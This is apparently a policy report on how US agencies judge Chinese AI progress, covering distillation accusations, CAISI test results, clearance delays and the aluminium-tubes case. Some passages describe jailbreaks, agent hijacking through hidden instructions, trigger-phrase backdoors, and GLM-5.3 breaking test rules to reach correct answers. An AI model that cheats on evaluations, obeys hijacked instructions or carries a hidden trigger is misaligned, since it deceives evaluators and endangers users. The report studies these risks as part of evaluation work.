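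In the joint report's foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee write that "federal investigations" have found Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Anthropic had made much the same claim about its own service nine months earlier. The NSA may have confirmed it independently in the meantime, and the report's classified annex may contain the proof. But the committees consulted AI developers and drew on the September advisory, so the claims by Anthropic, the agencies and Congress may all rest on one set of company records.

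The chairmen's claim about cyberattacks has a similar weakness. They cite an unnamed American developer's finding that a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model its developer had thought too dangerous to release. The government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found only that Zhipu's model was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. That doesn't show that it matched Mythos Preview, whose weights are private. The chairmen nevertheless concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, relying on the unnamed developer's finding for the comparison with the American frontier.

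### Who gains from which estimate

American developers benefit if officials believe that Chinese companies progress by copying. In the report that presented its evidence of distillation, Anthropic also argued that distillation at scale needs advanced chips and therefore strengthens the case for export controls. Those controls also hold back Anthropic's competitors. But the accusation hurt Anthropic commercially too, because by the summer it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors learned from its letter about Alibaba that a rival might be able to reproduce expensive work cheaply. Osmonbekov (2026) noted that existing export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation, which is why the company wanted government help.

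Nvidia has the opposite interest. It sells the chips that run open models, whoever trained them, and it loses sales when Washington tightens controls on China. On 22 July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Chinese open models "excellent" and opposed banning them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI, Jensen Huang says open-source models*). Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking the government to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures and leave distillation itself alone. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

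However, the companies don't always divide by business model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models, soon joined the letter, but Anthropic didn't. OpenAI could sign it and still complain about DeepSeek without contradicting itself, because the letter objects to broad restrictions, not to action against fraud. The White House took a similar position that week, defending legitimate distillation while accusing Moonshot of theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

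The companies' accounts can differ widely, as they did over Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 was the first real sign that Chinese laboratories "might actually just be really good at developing models." K3 had just beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one of Arena's coding leaderboards. The September advisory says that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3. Neither company is neutral, because Arena had signed the open letter and Anthropic was the alleged victim.

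Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 37 days before K3 came out. DeepSeek needed almost two months just to pre-train V3, and K3 is about four times as large. Moonshot must therefore have done most of K3's pre-training before it could use Fable 5, and could have used Fable's answers only in the last stages. This fits Caixin Global's summary of the advisory, which describes the data as used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both accounts could be partly right if Moonshot built a strong model and then improved it with Fable's answers. CyberScoop reports that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, so older ones could have contributed to earlier stages.

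Anthropic argues that outsiders can't see the distillation behind Chinese progress, and so mistake that progress for proof that export controls have failed. It is hard to dispute that outsiders can't see the distillation. In February, nobody outside MiniMax was better placed than Anthropic to say what MiniMax was taking from Claude. But the argument about export controls depends on how much Claude's answers improved MiniMax's models, which Anthropic couldn't see as clearly.

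### Does distillation explain Chinese progress?

Yusuf Mahmood, of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, and Kyle Chan gave different answers at the same House hearing on 16 April 2026. Mahmood said that Chinese AI development was "largely founded on" distilling American models. He based his main argument on Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months. He thought copying would naturally produce such a steady lag, and that independent innovation would be very unlikely to.

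A steady lag could have other causes, though. Chinese researchers read American papers, hire people who have worked in America and can see from each new American product what is possible. All of these would also keep Chinese laboratories a few months behind. Distillation, unlike these, requires access to the model. If American companies kept a new capability in house and Chinese laboratories still matched it on the usual schedule, distillation couldn't be the reason. If the lag grew instead, Mahmood's explanation would look stronger.

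Mahmood also pointed out that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. This suggests distillation, but by 2024 the web was full of text written by ChatGPT, and a model trained on web pages can learn to identify itself as ChatGPT without distillation. Mahmood's other evidence came mostly from OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's figures, and Mahmood conceded in the testimony that it was hard to estimate how far distillation was speeding up Chinese AI.

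Chan called the distillation campaigns serious but said they did "not fully explain" the progress, because Chinese laboratories had also made real efficiency gains, smuggled in chips and used computers overseas. Chan cited published methods that American researchers recognised as new as evidence of innovation, including a DeepSeek technique, since adopted by Z.AI, that reduces the computation needed to handle long texts. Distillation can't explain a method that doesn't appear in the American models' answers. But Chan didn't estimate how much each factor mattered, and some of them work together, since a laboratory needs chips to use distilled data.

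Toner told the Senate six days later that there was strong evidence of distillation, but public information didn't show how much it helped. Toner thought it was unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that China was following so quickly. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. It said Moonshot and MiniMax had used Claude much more broadly.

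Chan, Toner and Interconnects make the better case on the evidence published by that spring. The companies had shown that distillation happened on a large scale, but none had shown how many months it saved. The September advisory calls distillation the "core" of Chinese strategy but doesn't give a figure either. Officials need one because if distillation saves a laboratory one month, better account checks won't change the race much, but if it saves six, those checks might do more than another round of chip controls.

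### How an agency could check a company's claim

An analyst can begin with arithmetic. Anthropic dated Alibaba's campaign from 22 April to 5 June, which is 45 days, and counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts:

28.8 million ÷ 45 days ÷ 25,000 accounts ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

Many honest customers use a chatbot that much, so the volume per account proves little. The accusation depends on the evidence that the accounts were connected and that their requests were meant to produce training data.

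Linking the accounts is partly ordinary cyber investigation. In February, Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers using network addresses, payment methods, timing and other request metadata. The NSA has people who can check such links and may be able to compare them with intercepted messages. They would have to allow for requests unrelated to distillation. Lawfare describes distillation as an offshoot of a grey market that sells American AI services to customers in mainland China, and Anthropic found one reseller that mixed distillation with other requests across more than 20,000 accounts.

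Deciding what the requests were for takes machine learning skill. A long series of similar questions with a marking scheme might be training data for a rival model, or it might come from a business testing its customer service bot. Someone who has prepared training data could often tell which from the range of tasks and the form of the answers. The agency could ask for a random sample of exchanges, including some that the company considered innocent, and have its own staff sort them without seeing the company's labels. If the staff agreed with the company only about half the time, the agency should have much less confidence in the headline figure of 28.8 million.

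To estimate how much the data helped, the agency could train two copies of the same open-weight model, one on a sample of the extracted answers and the other on an equal amount of good data from elsewhere, and compare their scores. The difference would indicate what the American answers added. Someone with experience training models would still have to judge whether a result on a small model was likely to hold for one as large as K3. Few agencies are known to have such a person, and the public documents don't mention this kind of experiment.

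Courts could also test the claims, but so far the companies have avoided suing. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American firms had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. By contrast, a jury heard the evidence against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets, before convicting him in January 2026. No judge has yet made Anthropic or OpenAI show its records to the companies it accuses.

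### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence about distillation, and it has also been in a dispute with the Defense Department. The dispute began when the company sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger defence systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in two parallel court cases.

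The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction in one case, finding that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. The order didn't decide Anthropic's other case, filed in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., over a designation under a different law.

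A label about the safety of Anthropic's products doesn't by itself prevent the company from giving evidence to the government. In a September advisory, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, listed the Claude models that Chinese companies had targeted. The department was therefore still getting information about attacks on Claude during the dispute, whether from Anthropic or someone else. Anthropic can also share what it finds with the CIA and CAISI, which are outside the department.

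The dispute could still do harm that outsiders wouldn't notice. An Anthropic engineer who might once have phoned an NSA analyst about a strange pattern may now have to ask a lawyer first, and the analyst may be reluctant to rely on a company that the Pentagon calls a risk. No public evidence shows that this has happened. Analysts also have to consider that a company hoping the government will drop a damaging label has a reason to send it more warnings about China and make them sound urgent.

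## What does testing foreign models show?

When a Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights, American officials can test the model themselves without having to trust the developer or its American rivals. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published six evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. These are the best official measurements of how far published Chinese models trail American ones, but converting test scores into months of lag is less precise than it appears.

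CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). All six evaluations came out under the old name.

### How the tests work

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in the most detail. The testers downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. Z.ai therefore couldn't see the questions or substitute a different model. To check their setup, they repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and got the same results.

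They then gave Chinese and American models the same tasks. In CAISI's PortBench, a model rewrites a working program in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how well the new version works. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards taking control of the program. Questions from public tests can leak into training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorized answers. CAISI keeps PortBench private, which makes such a leak much less likely.

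To combine the results, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's ability scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI then estimates the lag by finding when American models first reached the Chinese model's level.

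The security tests cover two main weaknesses, jailbreaks and agent hijacking. A jailbreak is a way of wording a forbidden request so that the model complies. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for a user, such as an email. CAISI has also tested for political bias by asking questions in several languages and counting how many Chinese Communist Party talking points the answers agree with.

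### Is this like taking apart a captured fighter?

Intelligence agencies have long examined foreign weapons that they captured, bought or got from defectors. In September 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 fighter to Japan, where American and Japanese specialists took it apart before returning it. They found a heavy steel airframe and vacuum-tube electronics. The aircraft was very fast in a straight line but much less agile than Western analysts had feared.

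Testing a model's weights can correct an exaggerated reputation in the same way, and it is cheaper. Anyone can download an exact copy, and testers can run it thousands of times without wearing it out.

But engineers could see what the MiG was made of, whereas a model's weights are hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can read like a blueprint. A model's performance also depends on the instructions and software tools people give it, so two competent teams can get different scores from the same weights. And a Chinese company decides which model to publish, while Moscow didn't choose to send Belenko's aircraft to Japan.

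### The six evaluations

CAISI began with DeepSeek. On 30 September 2025, it compared three of the company's models (R1, V3.1 and an updated R1) with four American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than V3.1 in software engineering and hacking. The updated R1 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, but it complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow a hijacker's instructions.

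The second evaluation covered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It solved 40 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking test, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. On problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, it scored 93.1 percent and GPT-5 scored 91.8 percent. When asked in Chinese, it agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English, so a tester who used only English would have missed most of the bias.

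CAISI (2026) first gave a lag in months when it evaluated V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind American models. V4 scored 44 percent on PortBench, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5, but the scores on a graduate-level science test were much closer, at 90 and 96 percent. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented this as China losing ground, but CAISI wrote that the American lead "tends to" be about eight months, which describes a fairly steady gap.

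In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking ability. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack, a big change from the DeepSeek results.

Six days later CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only the hacking skills of Moonshot's K3 model. In their tests, K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5.

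The sixth evaluation, published on 17 September, found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports this finding and the company's own tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic is very likely the unnamed developer that two House committees relied on in November when they compared GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview. If so, the committees' main evidence of how GLM-5.3 compares with leading American models came from a competitor of Z.ai.

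Two testers with less at stake largely support the finding that GLM-5.3 is strong. Japan's AI safety institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Epoch AI's Barry placed it six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

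| Chinese model | Launch | CAISI publication | Delay | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, updated R1 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 6 weeks for V3.1, 8 months for R1 | None in months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | None in months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Up to a month | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
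| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | None in months |
| GLM-5.3 | By 17 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | At least a month | 6 to 7 months in hacking (Epoch AI) |

The GLM-5.3 evaluation appears to have been CAISI's latest on a Chinese model as of early December 2026. All six of its evaluations of Chinese models cover models from only three companies.

### Could the government publish within 72 hours?

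In June 2026, when only the first three evaluations were out, CNAS criticised the government in *Red Lines* (2026) for publishing each one weeks or months after the model's release, and after the technical work was complete. CNAS counted seven Chinese developers whose models posed serious security problems. It wanted the Commerce Department to publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.

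After GLM-5.2 came out, CAISI (2026) took 22 days to finish its assessment and another nine to publish it. Publishing at once would have saved the nine days with little loss of accuracy, but to meet the 72-hour deadline, CAISI would also have had to test the model about seven times as fast.

The K3 report took a week, and other quick assessments would probably have similar weaknesses. K3's weights were not yet public, and the way the model was hosted limited the testers to a few evaluations. UK AISI and CAISI based K3's overall hacking score on one benchmark and warned that its margin of error was wider than for other models. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

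In the same report, however, K3 did not achieve full control in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. Chance could hardly explain that difference. A small test can therefore show that a model is far from the frontier, even if it can't establish whether the model is five months behind or seven.

Speed is a bigger problem for results that need checking by hand. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke the rules to get its answers. A cheating model can look skilled until someone reads the records of what it did.

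A short, clearly provisional note within three days and a full report within a month would probably work best. The note would help because companies start using an open-weight model as soon as it appears, and officials want an answer while it is in the news. But officials tend to remember the first number they hear, as they did with DeepSeek's $5.6 million, so the note should give the model's lag as a range of months rather than a single figure.

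CNAS also argues for measuring what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, because a dangerous model is dangerous even if an American one is better. For an official worried about cyberattacks, K3's one successful run matters more than its rank. In that run, K3 took over a small, poorly defended network once it was inside, although the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An official deciding whether American companies can safely pause still needs to know how American and Chinese models compare.

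### Are the tests fair to Chinese models?

Results depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's tests it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI says it committed to its tests beforehand, which rules out choosing them to get a particular result, but they could still favour tasks that American companies train for.

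CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. GPT-5.5 and V4 both scored at least 95 percent on every mathematics test, so mathematics barely separated them. The gap in hacking was large, but CAISI had only one hacking score for V4, which it had estimated from part of the test. An official who cared mainly about scientific research would have seen a much smaller gap.

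CAISI's tables show how fragile its conversion of scores into months is. They give scores for both V4 and GLM-5.2 on eight tests. GLM-5.2 was more than three points better on only one, the hacking test on which V4's score was an estimate, and slightly worse on two. Yet CAISI matched V4 to a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to one from four months later. Between the two reports, it also dropped an abstract reasoning test on which V4 had done badly. The fall in the estimated lag from eight months to about six is therefore weak evidence that China was catching up.

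Weak instructions or tools can also make a model look worse than it is. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, tools and how much text the model may produce. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used an answer format supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that format. CAISI gives every model the same basic tools and budget, which makes the ranking fairer. But judging a military threat requires knowing what a skilled team could get from a model with better tools, which these tests don't show.

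Some of the early comparisons also mixed models of different ages. R1 was eight months old when CAISI published its comparison with GPT-5, which made DeepSeek look worse. The Kimi K2 Thinking report had the opposite problem. It compared a model from November 2025 with GPT-5 from August and Opus 4 from May. The later method, which finds the American model with the same ability, avoids most of this problem.

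CAISI also belongs to a department that promotes American AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists American dominance of international standards among its aims. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." That reasonably described the hacking results, but on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 89.0 percent and GPT-5 scored 89.8.

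The evaluations are more even-handed than the press statement. In the first, CAISI found that an American model could match V3.1 for 35 percent less money. Seven months later it reported a result less favorable to American companies: V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests.

Outsiders have more reason to worry about what CAISI leaves out. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship and had been blocked from publishing some assessments. The V4 and GLM-5.2 reports contain no results on political bias. CNAS says Chinese models are becoming more aligned with the Party with every release, but readers can no longer check that against new government figures. Khanna also complained about turnover in CAISI's leadership, where one head lasted four days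 in April and the next resigned in July after three months.

### What tests of published weights can't find

A test measures the model a company released, so it provides little evidence about any better model the company kept. It also doesn't show which chips or data the developer used, or how much of a score comes from distillation. The developer may disclose some of this. The model card *GLM-5.3*, a description Z.ai published with the weights, states that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from later training. An analyst could partly check this by comparing the two models' weights, but the comparison wouldn't show what the later training consisted of.

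Outside testers also can't get military versions. An army could take the public GLM-5.3, train it further on its own reports and connect it to its own planning software. CAISI's scores would give a rough idea of the model's abilities before those changes, but not of how well the changes worked.

Hidden behaviour is even harder to test for. A developer could give a model a backdoor, for example by training it to write insecure code only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 125 trillion three-word phrases, so a tester who tried a million a day would need more than 300,000 years to try them all. Looking inside the model might narrow the search, but no known method can prove that a model has no backdoor. CAISI's mission includes looking for backdoors, though its full report on GLM-5.2 doesn't describe any test for them. The House Homeland Security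 Committee (2026) and the House China committee warn in a joint report that ordinary evaluations may miss some differences in how Chinese models behave.

CAISI's safeguard results apply only to the model as published. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, so CAISI treats its jailbreak results as a minimum estimate of the risk.

### Do Chinese developers still publish their best models?

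Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, but some have started to wait before doing so. DeepSeek released V4 with open weights, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.2. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within 11 days of launching the model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Alibaba was already more selective in 2025, when it sold access to its large Qwen3-Max model without publishing the weights.

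The House committees report that some licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. That limits how freely businesses can use the models, but it wouldn't stop a government laboratory from downloading and testing them.

A delay of two weeks does analysts little harm, and Z.ai's stated reason was safety. If a company stopped publishing weights altogether, CAISI could still pay for access and send questions over the internet, like any customer. But the company would see the questions, and could close the account or answer from a different model. Testers also couldn't examine the weights or train the refusals away, and they couldn't repeat their tests once the company withdrew the model.

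## What stops analysts from asking outside experts?

Suppose an intercepted message describes how a Chinese laboratory trained an unreleased model. CAISI can't test the model, and the analyst who receives the message doesn't know whether the method would work. Some researchers at American companies and universities probably do. But legal limits, security rules and the researchers' own interests may delay their answer by months, and they prevent the analyst from asking some questions at all.

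### From the question to the answer

The analyst first has to work out what the question would reveal. If only ten people at the laboratory know that it trained the model with four bits per number and that the run failed in its third week, anyone who overhears a question containing both details will know that the Americans have a source close to the project. Leaving out the details makes the question safer, but the expert may then answer a different question from the one the analyst had in mind.

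The Cipher Brief article on the DeepSeek surprise says analysts must clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before they contact people in American industry, because the intelligence community views such contact as "foreign intelligence collection". The article cites no rule or example, so it is hard to tell how often analysts face these hurdles.

Analysts do have a legal reason for caution. Under Executive Order 12333, which has governed intelligence work since 1981, agencies may collect information about "United States persons" only under procedures the attorney general has approved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and most American companies. The restrictions followed investigations in the 1970s that exposed spying on Americans. An analyst can still phone an engineer at an AI company to discuss a published paper. But if the analyst also wants to ask what the company has noticed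 about its Chinese users, the call starts to look like collection, and a cautious analyst will consult a lawyer before asking.

Outside experts need a security clearance to read classified material. Applicants fill in a long form about their finances, travel and foreign contacts, investigators check the answers, and an adjudicator decides whether to grant access. AI researchers often have Chinese co-authors, colleagues or former students, so they may have more to declare than most applicants.

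A cleared expert then reads the message in a secure room built to prevent eavesdropping, without a phone or personal laptop. This is especially inconvenient for a machine learning researcher, who would normally test a doubtful method by looking up related papers and running a small experiment.

Even a Top Secret clearance doesn't give access to everything. Agencies keep their most sensitive sources in separate compartments, and each one requires its own approval. An expert might be allowed to see satellite images of a data centre but not the intercepts that would show what it is for. Even the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complains, in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), that barriers between military and intelligence programs impede its oversight of space activities. A visiting researcher has much less influence than the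 committee and would probably find it harder to get access.

Conflicts of interest are another obstacle. If an agency hires outside researchers, even part-time, a criminal law generally bars them from official work on matters that affect their own finances. Most people who have trained frontier models probably own shares in an AI company, and a judgment about Chinese progress could influence export controls, which could affect the value of those shares. Agencies can grant waivers, but that takes time too.

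The Senate bill would also stop ODNI from using its main management account to support analytic work by think tanks and other non-profits that take money from foreign governments. Money from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the closest intelligence allies, would be exempt. A think tank with a grant from Japan would be excluded, although Japan is an ally that also worries about Chinese AI.

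### How long a clearance takes

Czyz (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Personnel Vetting* that agencies took an average of 206 days to complete initial Top Secret clearances in early 2025, 92 days over their goal. By early 2026, the average for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, had fallen to 148 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting reform, projected an average of 146 days for the next quarter, almost twice its new target of 75.

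Both averages leave out the slowest 10 percent of cases. ClearanceJobs, a trade publication, gives a figure for industry applicants that includes them.

| Period | Cases | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | Initial Top Secret, fastest 90% | 206 days |
| January to March 2026 | High-risk, fastest 90% | 148 days |
| Mid-2026 | Initial Top Secret for industry, all cases | 243 days |

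The last figure, 243 days, may be the best guide to how long an engineer at an AI company would wait. It doesn't show that waits got longer in 2026, because it covers a different group and counts every case. Investigators took 97 of those days, and adjudicators then took 126 to reach a decision.

If an agency had begun clearing an expert on 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot launched K3, and the clearance had taken 146 days, the expert could not have read classified material until about 9 December. By then, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash.

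New employees can often start work sooner. In its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the council estimates that about 80 percent of workers begin after a preliminary check, although only about half the agencies supplied data. For high-risk posts, this check took 24 days on average. Starting early helps an agency that needs someone for unclassified work, but it probably doesn't help an analyst who needs an opinion on a Top Secret intercept.

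The official averages are also somewhat suspect. For *Personnel Security Clearances* (December 2025), GAO checked 305 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 39 percent inaccurate and another 24 percent incomplete. Of the 42 statistics on waiting times, 36 were inaccurate.

Most of the errors in waiting times came from one mistake at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does about 95 percent of the government's background investigations. Under ODNI's guidance, it should have removed the 10 percent of cases that took longest overall, then averaged each stage across the remaining cases. It also removed the slowest 10 percent at each stage, which made every stage look faster than it was. One department's average for the first stage came out at 28 days instead of 36. The mistake affected official figures from 2020 to 2024.

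The agency says it changed its method from the start of fiscal year 2025, so the mistake shouldn't explain the recent improvement. The Senate committee also accepts that clearances for new staff have become faster, though it shares GAO's concerns about the data. But the council's two documents for the same quarter of 2026 still give different averages for high-risk background investigations, 67 days in one and 60 in the other. ExecutiveGov reports that GAO still had clearance data on its list of priorities for ODNI in mid-2026.

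### What analysts may ask without sharing secrets

Under ODNI's *Analytic Outreach* (2013), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 205, outside experts have to be cleared only if they need classified or sensitive information. The directive instructs agencies to make open contact with outsiders a core part of analysis. Analysts may use this contact to explore ideas, look for other points of view or check their own reasoning. The experts can be American or foreign, and agencies may pay them.

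*Analytic outreach for intelligence* (Vogel and Knight, 2014) notes that under the policy, analysts should know the leading experts in their subjects. An analyst who covers Chinese AI should therefore know several people who train large models. The analyst could have sent them DeepSeek's V3 report the day it came out and asked whether the numbers made sense.

The directive doesn't cover recruiting sources or asking an expert, even indirectly, to collect information. An analyst may ask a researcher whether a Moonshot paper is convincing, but asking the researcher to find out which chips Moonshot uses would fall under the rules for human intelligence. Other policies also govern formal dealings with companies, so the directive is more useful for consulting individual researchers than for getting Anthropic's records.

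Analysts also have to coordinate before any outreach that takes place abroad or involves a foreign citizen. ODNI requires each agency to manage the counterintelligence risks but lets it set its own procedures, so the same phone call may take longer to arrange at some agencies than at others.

In the 2008 version of its directive on consulting outside experts, ODNI warned that "unnecessary or unreasonable restrictions" could leave debatable judgments unchallenged, according to FAS's *DNI Tells Analysts to Establish Broader Outside Ties*. The 2013 version doesn't repeat the warning. No public figures show how often analysts use the directive, on AI or any other subject, although it requires an annual report to the DNI.

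### Why experts may refuse

An expert who helps an analyst may get very little back. The analyst usually can't share the resulting paper or even say whether the advice was useful, though a professor who spends an evening explaining a training method might reasonably expect at least one of these. In 2008, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which campaigned against excessive government secrecy, complained that the CIA wouldn't let outsiders circulate even its unclassified translations and reports on foreign media.

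Access to secrets can also restrict a researcher's later work. People given access to the most sensitive intelligence agree to submit any writing that might draw on it for government review before publication. The obligation lasts for life. Suppose a researcher plans to publish on an unusual training method, then learns from an intercept that a Chinese laboratory has made it work. The researcher may now have to show that they had the idea before seeing the intercept, while competitors publish without waiting for review.

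Confidentiality agreements may also prevent company employees from answering. Someone who knows why four-bit training fails, for example, probably learned it on an employer's unreleased model and may not be free to explain it to anyone outside. The company may agree to help, but it will want its lawyers involved, and the agency will then get an answer the company has approved instead of the engineer's own explanation.

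Some researchers don't want to work with spy agencies. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Several AI companies have since sold models to the armed forces, so attitudes may have softened. Foreign researchers may also worry about trouble at home. A Chinese citizen who openly advised the CIA, for example, could put relatives in danger. Chinese Americans, who may know both the language and the people, have reason to fear suspicion from their own government. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some speakers at a House hearing in June 2026 cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

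### The aluminium tubes

Agencies can also have the right experts and ignore them. In early 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. A CIA analyst concluded that they were for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to produce material for a nuclear reactor or bomb. That would have meant Iraq was restarting its nuclear weapons program.

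The Energy Department employed the government's leading centrifuge specialists, who almost immediately disputed that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. The tubes were too narrow for an efficient centrifuge, their walls were about three times too thick, and their coating could react with the uranium gas. Iraq had also tested better rotors, made of other materials, before the 1991 Gulf War. Within weeks, the department found that the dimensions matched tubes Iraq had used for years in small artillery rockets. Its specialists accepted that Iraq could in theory turn the tubes into centrifuges, but thought this unlikely.

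The CIA kept its view and arranged its own spin tests of the tubes without involving the Energy Department. When Senate staff later asked why, a CIA analyst said the agency had paid for the tests and wanted to prove certain things with them. The CIA also hired outside contractors, who agreed with it after reviewing material the CIA gave them. The Army's rocket specialists also supported the CIA, arguing that the tubes were too finely made for rockets. Investigators later pointed out that an American rocket used the same alloy.

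In the October 2002 estimate, most agencies treated the tubes as strong evidence of a revived nuclear program. The Energy Department dissented on the tubes but accepted for other reasons that the program was restarting. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed on both points and cited the Energy Department's specialists. An unclassified version said only that "some" believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, so readers couldn't tell that the doubters included the government's best centrifuge experts. After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear program and concluded that the tubes had been for rockets.

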